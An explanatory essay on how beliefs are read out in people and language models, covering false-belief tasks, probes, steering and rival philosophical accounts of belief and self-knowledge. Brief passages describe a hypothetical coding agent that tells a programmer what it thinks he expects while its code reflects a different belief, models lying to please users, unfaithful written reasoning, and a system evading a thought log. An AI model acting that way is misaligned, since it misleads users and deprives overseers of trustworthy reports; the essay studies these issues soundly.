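# What it means to read out a belief, in people and in AI systems

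## Having, knowing and reporting a belief

A belief is the state of taking something to be true. In ordinary English the word can suggest faith or hesitation, but philosophers and psychologists also use it for obvious certainties, such as the belief that one has a head or that there is a mug on the desk. People find out what others believe by asking them, by watching what they do and, in laboratories, by scanning their brains. Researchers now use corresponding methods on language models, the AI systems that produce text. A readout is any procedure that uses evidence about a mind to produce a statement of what that mind believes.

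Philosophers disagree about whether a belief is a record stored in the mind, a pattern of behaviour, or an interpretation that others place on someone. They agree much more about the vocabulary for discussing beliefs.

### Attitudes and degrees

Most philosophers class belief as a propositional attitude, a stance someone takes towards a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and its German translation express the same one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the standard form as "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude and P the proposition. Suppose Ines believes that the train is late, her brother hopes that it is, and another passenger fears that it is. All three attitudes are towards the same proposition, but only Ines's is a belief, so a readout has to identify the attitude as well as the proposition.

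Ines also does not have to be thinking about the train to have a belief about it. A belief is occurrent while the person has it in mind and dispositional, or standing, the rest of the time. Most beliefs are dispositional nearly all the time.

Beliefs also vary in strength. A degree of belief, or credence, is a number from 0 (certain that the proposition is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). A bet is the usual way to give this number a meaning. Suppose someone thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed. If p is their credence that it is open, then p = 3(1 − p), so p = 0.75. They should therefore pay up to 75 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the restaurant is open and nothing otherwise.

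Lotteries are a problem for the idea that belief is simply a high enough credence. Someone with one ticket in a large, fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still regard the matter as open. The same person believes outright that their son is at school, though their credence in that is well below 0.9999. Whether belief and credence are two attitudes or one remains unsettled.

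### Three senses of access

Saying that someone has "access" to a belief can mean that the belief affects what they do, that they know they have it, or that they can report it. In ordinary life, these three don't always occur together.

Suppose Marta has lent her brother Paul 2,000 euros, due back in June. In April she plans her summer, books the cheaper flat and leaves the 2,000 euros out of her budget. When a friend asks whether Paul will pay, she says "Of course" and means it. Her plans are based on the belief that he won't, but she does not know she has it. In May she notices that the money is missing from her budget and realises that she never expected it back. On Sunday, at their parents' table with Paul there, she cannot bring herself to say so.

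One could object that Marta's state in April was mere caution, not a belief. Stich, in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, holds that beliefs differ from the other mental states that help produce them in two ways. Beliefs are accessible to consciousness, and they combine with one another in inference. Marta's state fits the first criterion poorly but the second fairly well, since it entered into her arithmetic. How much weight each criterion should carry depends on what a belief is.

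The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives starker cases. People who memorise word pairs such as "bird" and "truck" recall hardly any of them two weeks later, yet they may relearn the forgotten pairs faster than they would learn new ones. They have retained something that affects their performance, but they don't know they have it. Whether it counts as a belief is, again, open to argument. In the opposite case, a Muscovite in 1937 thinks Stalin's purges are wrong, knows that he thinks so, and keeps quiet.

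In a 1978 essay, the philosopher Daniel Dennett drew a similar distinction between computational access, public access and the access of personal consciousness. He observed that parts of the visual system must use information about changes in the inner ear, though the person is not aware of that information.

### Maxi and the moved chocolate

Psychologists use "mindreading" to mean working out what someone thinks, wants or believes. Their best-known test of it comes from an experiment that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983. In the test's story, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in the blue cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to the green one. The person being tested has to say where Maxi will look when he comes back for his chocolate.

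Adults say the blue cupboard, since that is where Maxi thinks it is, but young children say the green one. Wimmer and Perner told each child two such stories. According to the study's abstract, reprinted in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, none of the 3- to 4-year-olds pointed to the right place in both, while 57% of 4- to 6-year-olds and 86% of 6- to 9-year-olds did. Forgetting explains little of this, because the 4- to 6-year-olds who answered wrongly had forgotten the original location only about a fifth of the time. Children who answered correctly could usually also work out what the character would say, given his belief. When he wanted to mislead a rival or help a friend, 85% of the time they had him send the rival to where he thought the object wasn't, and the friend to where he thought it was.

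The test works only if the belief is false. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, trace this reasoning to a 1978 debate about chimpanzees, in which Dennett and others pointed out that one can often predict what someone will do without considering their mind. If the chocolate is still in the blue cupboard, a child can answer "blue" just by knowing where the chocolate is. Reading Maxi's mind and consulting the facts give different answers only when Maxi is wrong. Likewise, testing any readout only on true beliefs cannot show whether it detects beliefs or facts.

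The pattern of errors fits this reasoning. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 178 studies with 591 test conditions and found that preschoolers go from below chance to above chance with age in every country the studies covered. A child guessing between two cupboards would be right half the time. The youngest children do worse because they consistently name the place where the chocolate really is.

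A wrong answer on the false-belief task is harder to interpret. Bloom and German argue that the task requires more than mindreading, because the child must also follow a story with two characters, remember two locations and hold back the obvious answer. Three-year-olds also fail a version in which nobody has a false belief. Someone photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the child has to say what the photograph shows. Bloom and German conclude that failing the task is weak evidence about a child's grasp of minds, while passing it would be informative.

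Even children who pass the false-belief test may not understand belief. Medical Xpress (2021) reports experiments by the psychologist William Fabricius in which Maxi's mother comes in and leaves the chocolate where it is. Many young children then predict that Maxi will look in the wrong box. Fabricius thinks they reason from what Maxi can see at the moment: he can't see the chocolate, so he doesn't know where it is, so he will get it wrong. In the standard story, children can reach the correct answer this way without understanding belief. He thinks they understand it only at 6 or 7. If he is right, the false-belief story needs to be checked against the true-belief one, even though the true-belief story is useless as a test by itself.

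Some researchers have recorded where a child looks in anticipation instead of asking for a spoken answer, since this might show a grasp of belief that the child cannot yet put into words. The results have been disappointing. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, published in 2021, concluded that one prominent test of this kind cannot assess false-belief understanding in 2-year-olds. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) tested an easier distinction, between a person who knows where an object is and one who doesn't. The eye movements of 703 adults reflected this distinction, but those of 521 toddlers did not do so in the way the researchers had predicted. The team could not say whether the toddlers lacked the understanding or failed to show it.

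The adult answer is odd too, because Maxi might know that his mother always keeps sweets in the green cupboard, and would then sensibly look there. Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026), in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*, use this example to argue that the story has one correct answer only because listeners fill the gaps with the same assumptions. Outside stories, the evidence nearly always fits more than one belief.

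### Applying a theory, or simulating

The two classic explanations of how people draw conclusions about someone's mind from such limited evidence are that they apply a theory and that they use themselves as a model.

On the theory account, people hold general principles about how minds work, mostly without being able to state them. One such principle, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), is that someone who wants an outcome and believes that a certain action will bring it about will, other things being equal, decide to do it. Together with the principle that people think things are where they last saw them, this predicts that Maxi will go to the blue cupboard. In one version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) traces to Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman, children revise their theory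 as evidence comes in, as scientists do, and typically add the concept of a false belief at about four.

The simulation account doesn't need most of the principles. A chess player can predict an opponent's move by imagining sitting on the other side of the board, deciding what to play, and attributing that decision to the opponent. To predict where Maxi will look for his chocolate, we can imagine having put it in the blue cupboard and gone out, and then decide where we would look. Simulation uses one's own mind as a model of the other person's. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compared it to predicting how an aeroplane will behave by building a model and testing it, rather than by calculating from aerodynamics.

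If people understand others by simulating them, they should often attribute their own beliefs to others, because it takes effort to keep their own knowledge out of the simulation. This could explain why a three-year-old says Maxi will look in the green cupboard, but so could the theory account, on which the child doesn't yet have a concept of false belief. The mistake therefore can't show which account is right. Many researchers now think that people both simulate others and use a theory of how minds work.

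Dennett suspected that simulating another mind relies on a hidden theory of it. Someone who imagines being a suspension bridge in a high wind can draw only on what they know of physics, and he saw no reason why imagining another person's beliefs should be different. Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman replied that people are alike in a way that a person and a bridge are not, so one person can run the same process as another without any theory of it. That seems right for people, but it also suggests that simulation becomes less reliable as the target becomes less like us, as language models are. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) notes that their architecture is unlike the brain's and that they share no evolutionary or cultural history with us. They did learn from human writing, so simulation may work better for them than for a bridge, though less well than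 for a person.

### From text to activations

A language model takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. With the input "New Orleans is in", which is Herrmann and Levinstein's example, it goes roughly like this:

1. The program cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks.
2. It replaces each token with a long list of numbers, called an embedding.
3. The first layer revises every list. A mechanism called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the list for "Orleans" takes in something from "New". A small neural network then reworks each list separately.
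4. The next layer does the same to the results, and so on through the stack.
5. From the final list for the last token, "in", the model computes a probability for every possible next token. "Louisiana" should get a high one and "banana" almost none.

To write a passage, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the whole computation again. The numbers that the layers compute are the model's activations, and the model's parameters determine how the layers compute them. Training adjusts the parameters over an enormous amount of text so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Developers then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers.

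The probability a language model gives to a next word is not a degree of belief. A good model gives "wall" a probability near 1 after "Humpty Dumpty sat on a", but that doesn't show that it believes Humpty Dumpty existed. Some sceptics say that a system built to predict words can't know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses a goal with the means to it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans keep track of many truths. A model might likewise keep track of truth because doing so helps it predict text, though whether any model does is an empirical question.

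One way to look for a belief in a model is to use a probe, a small, separate classifier that receives the model's activations but not the text. Researchers run many sentences through the model, label each one true or false, and fit the probe to predict the label from the activations. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to telling from a brain scan alone whether a person believes the claim they are considering. Probes have worked well on other subjects. For example, researchers recovered the state of the board from the activations of a model trained on the board game Othello.

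Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but this example uses only two, a and b. The trained probe computes the score 3a − b and converts it to a probability of "true" with the standard formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)). For a sentence with activations (1, 2), the score is 1 and the probability is about 0.73.

Steering changes the activations instead of reading them. The experimenter adds a vector, another list of numbers, to the activations at some layer, then lets the model continue and observes what it writes. Adding (−1, 0) to the activations for the sentence above moves them to (0, 2), where the score is −2 and the probe returns 0.12. That drop follows from the probe's formula, so the experimenter also checks whether the model's answers change. If they don't, the probe may have found a pattern that the model doesn't use.

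### Asking, watching and looking inside

Asking people what they believe works only if they know the answer and are willing to give it. In April Marta would have misled her questioner in good faith, and the Muscovite would have done so deliberately. Watching people requires only that the belief affect what they do, and Marta's budget revealed her belief a month before she was aware of it. But behaviour depends on desires as well as beliefs, so someone who leaves an umbrella at home may expect sunshine or may like getting wet.

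Researchers can easily ask a language model what it believes, or study what it writes or does in situations they have arranged. Betting, the classic way to measure a person's credence, is of little use because a model cannot collect its winnings and may not be motivated by money anyway. Models are easier than people to study from the inside. Researchers can read every activation, alter any of them and rerun the model from exactly the same starting state, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. But the activations are unlabelled numbers, so researchers have to work out what they represent, usually starting with sentences they already know to be true or false.

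## Is a belief an inner record, a pattern of behaviour or an interpretation?

Henrik, who runs an engineering office, holds that women are as good at engineering as men, and he means it. He tells his friends so, can cite the research, and gives the same answer in anonymous surveys. But he checks the women's calculations twice and the men's once. When Sofia, a junior colleague, finds the flaw in a design, he is surprised, though he wouldn't have been if one of the men had found it.

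Whether Henrik believes what he professes, and how we could find out, depends on what a belief is. Philosophers have three main accounts.

### An inner record

Representationalists hold that a belief is a state inside the believer that stands for some state of affairs and plays a certain part in the believer's thinking. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the best-known version of this view. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, draw two requirements from his work. The state has to cause behaviour, and reasoning with it has to follow the patterns of everyday psychology. If Ines believes that her brother is on a train and that the train is late, those two beliefs should tend to produce a third, that he will be late.

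This account is attractive because beliefs explain what people do. Marta left Paul's 2,000 euros out of her budget because something in her head registered that he wouldn't pay. Her budget was evidence of that state, which could have existed even if she had never drawn up a budget.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, finds two ideas, information and use, in most theories of how a state comes to represent one thing rather than another. On the first, a state represents what it carries information about, as some neurons in the visual system represent edges because they fire when edges are in view. On the second, what a state represents depends on the behaviour it goes on to produce. Theories based on information work well for perception but poorly for abstract matters such as addition or democracy. Those based on use handle abstract matters better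 but often allow several interpretations of a state, so theorists increasingly appeal to both ideas.

A successful readout would find a state that varies with some fact and show that the system relies on it. The Othello model is a clear example. Researchers trained it only on lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board, yet their probes recovered the contents of the 64 squares with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers altered the activations so that the probes read a black square as white, the model chose moves better suited to the altered board.

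If representationalists are right, there is a fact about which records Henrik has, whether or not anyone can find out. He may have two that conflict, one he draws on when he talks and another when he hands out work. Or he may have a single belief, in equality, and a habit of double-checking that isn't a belief because it doesn't combine with anything else he thinks. To tell which is true, someone would have to examine his brain much more closely than anyone can.

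Some AI systems keep records that anyone can read. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes a simulated town whose residents are language agents, programs that combine a language model with a file of memories in plain English. The program feeds the important memories to the model, which plans the agent's next day. One agent, whose initial goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that for such an agent, believing something consists in having a sentence in the file that says so. But a sentence that the program never retrieved would not influence the agent, so even here, anyone reading out its beliefs has to check that the system uses the record.

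### A pattern of behaviour

Dispositionalists think a person can believe something without having an inner record of it. For Ruth Barcan Marcus, to believe something is to be disposed, given one's desires and circumstances, to act as if it were true. Robert Stalnaker defined belief and desire together. On his account, to believe that the shop is open is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were open and one's other beliefs were true. Dispositionalists can explain why people attributed beliefs to one another so well for thousands of years without knowing what went on in the brain, because on their view people could observe what belief consists in.

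Eric Schwitzgebel's version covers what a person would conclude and feel as well as how they would behave, so Henrik's surprise counts as well as his double-checking. Someone who fits only part of the pattern is a borderline case. Henrik argues for equality and feels sure of it, but he doesn't expect good work from Sofia, so in Schwitzgebel's terms he is in between believing and not believing. On this view, there is no yes-or-no answer to whether he really believes it, just as there is none to whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

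The right readout is then a description of how Henrik speaks, acts and reacts across many situations. Reducing this to a yes or no would lose information, and an interview alone would show only the part of the pattern in which he looks like a believer.

Because Schwitzgebel's account of belief includes feelings, language models could be at most borderline believers if they aren't conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that if advanced aliens arrived, we could plausibly know that they had beliefs while remaining unsure whether they were conscious. I think most people would agree about the aliens, though someone could reply that we would already be assuming they were conscious.

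### The best interpretation

In 1974 David Lewis asked his readers to imagine working out what a man called Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean, given all the physical facts about him and nothing else. Donald Davidson had set the same problem a year earlier, but allowed the interpreter only the person's behaviour.

An interpreter has to work out what a speaker means, believes and wants all at once. Suppose Karl looks out of the window, says "Regn" and picks up an umbrella. If we knew that "Regn" meant "rain", we could infer that he believes it is raining, and if we knew he believed that, we could guess what the word means. At the start we know neither, and the umbrella is evidence of his belief only if he wants to stay dry. The interpreter looks for the combination of meanings, beliefs and desires that makes the best sense of everything Karl says and does.

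Interpretationists hold that an interpretation of a system's behaviour can capture everything there is to its beliefs. Davidson wrote that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's beliefs is all there is to learn. For Dennett, any system whose behaviour we can predict well by treating it as a rational agent is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He excludes things like thermometers by requiring that treating the system as a rational agent explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply the idea to AI. Their definition, quoted in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), is that a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions sufficiently well.

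One hypothesis is that Henrik thinks women are worse engineers but wants to look fair. This predicts the double-checking, but it also predicts that he would drop the pretence in an anonymous survey, and he doesn't. Another is that he believes in equality but expects clients to make more fuss about a woman's mistake. In that case he should check only the work that goes to clients. If both hypotheses fail, an interpreter might give him one set of beliefs for conversation and another for running the office, which philosophers call fragmentation. The readout is whichever hypothesis predicts best, though two may predict equally well.

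Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that anything that works by predicting the next word is bound to give incoherent probabilities, which a bookmaker could exploit. Suppose a model gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 and no rain 0.6 as well. By those probabilities, 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that returns $1 if it rains, and also for one that returns $1 if it doesn't. A model that bought both would spend $1.20 and get back $1 whether or not it rained. This incoherence would rule out belief only if believers had to be perfectly rational, and people aren't. The definition requires only that prediction be good enough, which makes belief a matter of degree or of where one draws the line.

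### A model that answers one way and acts another

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent whether a function returns prices in ascending order. The agent says yes. A minute later, it writes a program to find the lowest price by taking the last item in the list the function returns. That would be correct only if the prices were in descending order.

A representationalist would look for the activations that encode the order of the list, alter them and see what changes. If the answer and the program change, both rely on the same state, and the mistake probably arose between that state and the code. If only the answer changes, the model has a record that it uses for answering questions but not for programming.

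A dispositionalist would run the episode many times, rewording the question and varying the task. The agent might answer "ascending" 95 times in 100 but write 40 of its 100 programs as if the order were descending. The readout would be those figures and the conditions that change them. Chalmers suggests treating language models similarly. A model that keeps giving the same wrong answer probably has a false belief, but one whose answer depends on the prompt may be in between, as Henrik is.

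An interpretationist would look for a goal that makes sense of both actions. Perhaps the programmer's question suggested that the order was ascending and the agent wanted to agree, while its program reflected what it believed. If so, asking whether the prices are in *descending* order should change the agent's answer but not its program. Goldstein and Levinstein consider a more general version of this idea, that a model's answers shift because it has a stable aim, such as pleasing the user. The shifts would then be evidence that the model is lying, which is compatible with its having beliefs.

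One team could run all of these experiments on the same model.

### Logging a model's thoughts

Much research looks for concepts inside language models. Chalmers argues that this isn't enough, because a model with the concepts *kill* and *humans* both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The model's attitude to the proposition matters too, since a model that believes an earthquake has happened is very different from one that has an earthquake as its goal. He calls for propositional interpretability, which means explaining a system in terms of its attitudes to propositions.

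His central challenge to researchers is "thought logging". A second system would take in the computational facts about a model, and where necessary facts about its surroundings, and list the model's attitudes as they come and go. Chalmers illustrates the format with a chess move. For the coding agent, a log might run like this:

- Judgment (credence 0.9): the programmer expects ascending order.
- Goal: agree with the programmer.
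- Judgment (credence 0.8): the prices run from highest to lowest.
- Goal: find the lowest price.
- Action: take the last item.

With such a log, researchers could see why the answer and the program disagreed. The log could never be complete, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that either it is raining or Karl is in Oslo, and there is no end to beliefs of this kind. Chalmers would limit the log to the judgments active at the time, or let researchers search for the attitudes they care about. He would also like it to include the model's reasons.

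No existing method comes close. Chalmers goes through the main ones:

- **Editing.** Researchers located the layer that matters most when a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and retrained it to produce "Rome". The edited model even advised flying to Rome to see the tower. But given "Rome has a tower called", it didn't come up with the Eiffel Tower, which is odd if it believed the tower was there.
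- **Probes.** Researchers usually need a separate probe, with its own labelled examples, for each proposition, so they can't discover a thought that they hadn't anticipated.
- **Sparse autoencoders.** These are networks that rewrite a model's activations as a much longer list in which nearly every number is zero. The largest one in a study of the model Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million units, with only about 100 active at a time. One of them responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. This method can turn up the unexpected, but it mostly finds concepts, and the bridge unit sometimes responded to other bridges.
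- **Written reasoning.** When a model reasons in text before answering, it produces ready-made propositions. They often misstate why it gave its answer, and they leave a lot out.

Chalmers also raises a difficulty that better tools wouldn't remove. Many philosophers hold that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. On an imaginary planet where the rivers contain a different liquid that looks and tastes like water, a person whose brain worked just like Ines's would be thinking about that liquid. If this is right, nobody could tell what a model's thoughts are about from its computations alone. Chalmers replies that the log could be based partly on facts about the environment, or could use a description such as "the clear liquid around here", which would usually be enough.

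Chalmers answers critics who say that AI systems have no minds, and so no beliefs, by proposing a broader category, generalised propositional attitudes, which don't require a mind. Even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he similarly credits language models with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Researchers can then go ahead without settling whether AI systems have minds, but we learn less from an entry in the log than we would from the same words about Henrik. The entry's value depends on how well it can be used to predict what the model will do. Chalmers also admits that a sophisticated system could find ways to evade the log.

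### Why behaviour still matters

An engineer designing a footbridge assumes that it will be packed with people from end to end. She bases her calculations on this and keeps her other assumptions consistent with it, but she doesn't believe it. Philosophers call this attitude acceptance. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that current probes couldn't distinguish it from belief. An accepted proposition can influence a model's output, turn up across many subjects and fit with the model's other states, so it can meet much the same criteria as a belief. However, belief responds to evidence and stays the same from one setting to the next, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. The engineer would drop her assumption if she were only guessing how many people would cross the bridge on a rainy day.

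Friedman and Duede want research on language models to start from behaviour, varying the prompts, the tools available and how much of the conversation the model can see. They draw a parallel with neuroscience research on fish that find their way by producing electric fields. Scientists had studied how these fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. They learned only by watching the fish hunt that such signals were mostly communication, and that prey produced narrower ones. When they tried narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

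Friedman and Duede's argument is convincing against a probe trained and tested on one kind of sentence. It is weaker against looking inside models in general, because researchers could record activations while varying the stakes and the evidence. Friedman and Duede don't dismiss such work, but they doubt it will be the main part of the explanation.

Goldstein and Levinstein are more optimistic about inner representations. They test language models against five conditions philosophers have set for representation. Inner states should carry information about the world, cause behaviour, support sensible reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from selection. They conclude that the models have robust representations of the world, but they acknowledge contrary evidence. For example, models that learn "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", and the Othello model may choose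 its moves using thousands of one-off rules.

Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have the steady dispositions to act that belief also requires. Some evidence suggests that they do. In a bargaining game where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses, an early version of ChatGPT made higher offers if it had previously played the second role. Coding agents break a large task into parts, test their work and change their plans when something fails. The evidence against is that users set the agents' goals, and agents that start each session with a blank memory can't build up a lasting set of beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious problem is instability, since a small change in wording can produce very different behaviour. They suggest, as one possible response, that each conversation involves a separate agent with its own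 beliefs. Models could then still have beliefs, but a readout from one conversation would reveal little about the next.

Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question to be easier for representationalists than for interpretationists, because researchers have complete access to a model's insides but only limited evidence from its behaviour. Friedman and Duede disagree, though less than it seems. Whether a representation guides a model consistently across prompts is partly a question about behaviour, and Goldstein and Levinstein consider it open.

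### Trained only to predict text

Some sceptics think language models have no beliefs to read. In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues described a language model as a "stochastic parrot" that strings words together based on how they combined in its training data, without reference to meaning. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns that words such as "knows" and "believes" make these systems seem more human than they are. He argues that a bare language model only models which words are likely to follow which. It may contain knowledge as an encyclopedia does, but saying that Wikipedia *knew* where Burundi was would be a figure of speech. On this view, because the model only predicts words, its inner workings can't be sensitive to whether those words are true.

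Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, answer this last step by distinguishing a goal from the means to it. Their example is an investor who cares only about her returns. To choose between a share and a savings account, she multiplies each possible return by how likely she thinks it is and adds up the results. She doesn't care about the likelihoods for their own sake, but she needs them to do the sum.

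The same happened in the Othello model, which was trained only to predict but came to represent the board. So Shanahan's inference fails, and we can't tell what goes on inside a system from its training goal alone.

It is less clear that predicting human writing encourages a model to track truth in particular. Every list of Othello moves comes from a real board, so keeping track of the board always helps. But people write down myths, mistakes and lies as well as facts. In a careless forum post, the next word after "the capital of Australia is" may well be "Sydney", and a model needs to know what people get wrong to predict it. The best predictor might track both the facts and the errors, but a fairly good one might track only what different kinds of people tend to write. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that some conditions favour accurate beliefs and others favour having none. Later training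 adds some pressure towards truth because it rewards true answers, though imperfectly.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that language models' outputs have no meaning, however useful readers find them, because the models lack the intentions that fix what words mean. For example, Sita sees something stuck in the window, takes it for the flying kind of bat and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is actually a cricket bat. Everyone else can see this and assumes she means the cricket bat, but most people would still judge that what she said was false, because she intended "bat" to mean the animal.

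Others reply that a speaker can borrow a word's meaning from the community. Someone whose only information about the mathematician Peano is one false sentence can still use the name to talk about him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing also requires an intention. A person who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't using it to talk about the emperor.

One argument against intentions in language models relies on the claim that a model encodes "bat" with the same vector whether the word means the animal or the sports equipment. That is true only of the initial embedding. By the later layers, "bat" has different activations after "cave" than after "cricket". This removes one reason for thinking that a model couldn't have intentions, though it doesn't prove that it has any.

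A model might have beliefs even if its outputs were meaningless. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a person can recite French sentences by sound, without knowing the language, and still have plenty of beliefs. Meaningful outputs also wouldn't be enough to show that a model believes anything. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) defends the idea that even new text from a model can inherit its meaning from the human writing behind it, as a photocopy does. The paper then raises a problem for this idea, which is how models could refer to new things. If inheritance is enough for meaning, a model can produce a true and meaningful sentence that is no evidence of what it believes.

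## Rival accounts of how people know their own beliefs

Nadia is thinking over a job offer from a firm. She concludes that the firm is in financial trouble and decides to turn the job down. She hasn't spoken or moved, so her husband, across the room, doesn't know what she has concluded, but if he asks, she can tell him at once.

Asking people what they believe only works because they usually know. The traditional explanation is introspection, a way of knowing one's own mental states that differs in kind from the way anyone else knows them. In *How we know our own minds*, Carruthers (2009) argues, against most other philosophers, that nobody can introspect their beliefs or decisions. On his account, people work out what they have concluded much as someone else would, but with more evidence. He compares his account with three that keep introspection.

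### Four accounts of self-knowledge

Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich think people have two separate mechanisms. Mindreading infers what someone thinks from their behaviour and situation, while a much simpler monitoring mechanism deals with one's own mind. Peters (2018), in *Introspection, mindreading, and the transparency of belief*, quotes their description of the monitoring mechanism. It copies a representation from the "Belief Box", which is shorthand for the role that beliefs play in thinking, and puts "I believe that" in front of the copy. From "The firm is in trouble" it produces "I believe that the firm is in trouble". On this account, Nadia doesn't have to observe herself or infer anything to know what she believes. She uses mindreading on herself only to explain her own behaviour, such as why she was short with the recruiter.

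Peters objects that the mechanism would need to distinguish beliefs from other attitudes. Nadia could believe, suppose or doubt that the firm is in trouble, and the words after "that" would be the same. Nichols and Stich don't explain how the mechanism makes this distinction. But they allow that there may be a set of mechanisms, and if each were connected to only one kind of attitude, that connection would determine which kind of attitude it reported. They would still have to explain how each mechanism came to use the right verb.

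On another account, people use a single faculty to work out what anyone thinks, themselves included. This faculty receives information about other people through the senses, and it also receives the person's own beliefs and decisions through an inner channel. Nadia's faculty receives her husband's frown through her senses and her own decision through the inner channel, and in both cases it produces a statement about what somebody thinks. This avoids a duplication in Nichols and Stich's account, where both mechanisms have to use the concept of belief.

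In Alvin Goldman's view, introspection comes before understanding other people. It detects patterns of neural activity and labels the kind of mental state they belong to. It labels strong activity in one class of cells "pain" and in another "tickle", and does something similar with beliefs. People understand others by simulating them, which requires introspection. To predict how her husband will take some news, Nadia has to imagine hearing it in his place and introspect her own reaction.

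Peters doubts that anyone could learn which pattern goes with "I believe". When the pattern for belief occurs in Nadia, she is aware only that the firm is in trouble. She could believe this when it is false, or not believe it when it is true, so she can't learn what the pattern means from the fact. An innate link would avoid this problem, but then someone would have to explain why it evolved.

Alison Gopnik and Carruthers defend the remaining account, which also has just one faculty but no inner channel for beliefs. On this account, people know their own beliefs by turning mindreading on themselves. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle held a similar view in 1949, writing that John Doe finds out about John Doe in the same way, in principle, as he finds out about Richard Roe. Alex Byrne, reviewing Carruthers's 2011 book on the subject for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, calls him Ryle's heir.

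### From inner speech to "I believe"

Carruthers calls his version the interpretive sensory-access theory. It explains Nadia's knowledge of her own conclusion roughly as follows:

1. Her brain produces perceptions, mental images and inner speech. When she attends to one of these, the brain broadcasts it, which means that it becomes available to many systems at once, including those for memory, planning and mindreading.
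2. The mindreading faculty needs these broadcasts to understand other people, since it can't interpret a smile without receiving the sight of one. Having received it, the faculty can also conclude "I am seeing someone smile". Carruthers therefore accepts that people know their own perceptions and images without interpretation.
3. The brain does not broadcast judgements and decisions. Nadia's judgement that the firm is in trouble affects what she says and does, but it never reaches the mindreading faculty.
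4. What does reach the faculty is what the judgement gives rise to, perhaps the inner sentence "They're going under", an image of an empty office and a sinking feeling.
5. The faculty interprets this evidence quickly and unconsciously, along with what it knows of her situation, and gives out "I believe that the firm is in trouble".

Nadia can know what she has decided while sitting still, which looks like a counterexample because she isn't doing anything for the faculty to interpret. Carruthers replies that she has been talking to herself. On his account, she knows she has decided to refuse because she "heard" herself think "I'll say no", and the faculty interprets that sentence as it would if her husband had said it aloud.

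Carruthers defines a decision strictly, as something that settles what a person will do without further reasoning. By this definition, Nadia's thought "I'll say no" isn't a decision. It leads her to refuse only because she takes it to express a decision and wants to stick to what she has decided. People who use the word more loosely can reasonably say that thinking "I'll say no" is deciding, and that Nadia is therefore directly aware of her decision.

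On this theory Nadia still has an advantage over her husband, because she knows of her belief through her inner speech, which an outside observer can't hear. In that sense she has privileged access to it. Byrne points out in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that whether access involves interpretation is a separate question from whether it is reliable. Seeing that something is red takes no interpretation in Carruthers's sense, yet people can be wrong about colours. Nadia may also interpret herself and nearly always be right. Carruthers cautions that having more evidence doesn't always make people more accurate.

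In *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, Carruthers suggests why people don't feel that they are interpreting themselves. He proposes that the mindreading faculty contains two rules. If someone thinks they are in a certain mental state, the faculty concludes that they are, and if they think they aren't, it concludes that they aren't. When Nadia's husband says "Lyon, lovely", she may wonder whether he is being sarcastic. When the same words run through her own head, the faculty assumes that she means what she thinks she means, so it settles on its first interpretation and she doesn't notice that she has interpreted anything.

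Byrne replies that these rules would explain why people think they can't be wrong about their own minds, which is different from thinking that they know their minds without interpretation. He doubts that ordinary people have ever considered whether such knowledge involves interpretation. If he is right, Carruthers has explained away an intuition that few people have, though his opponents can't rely on it either.

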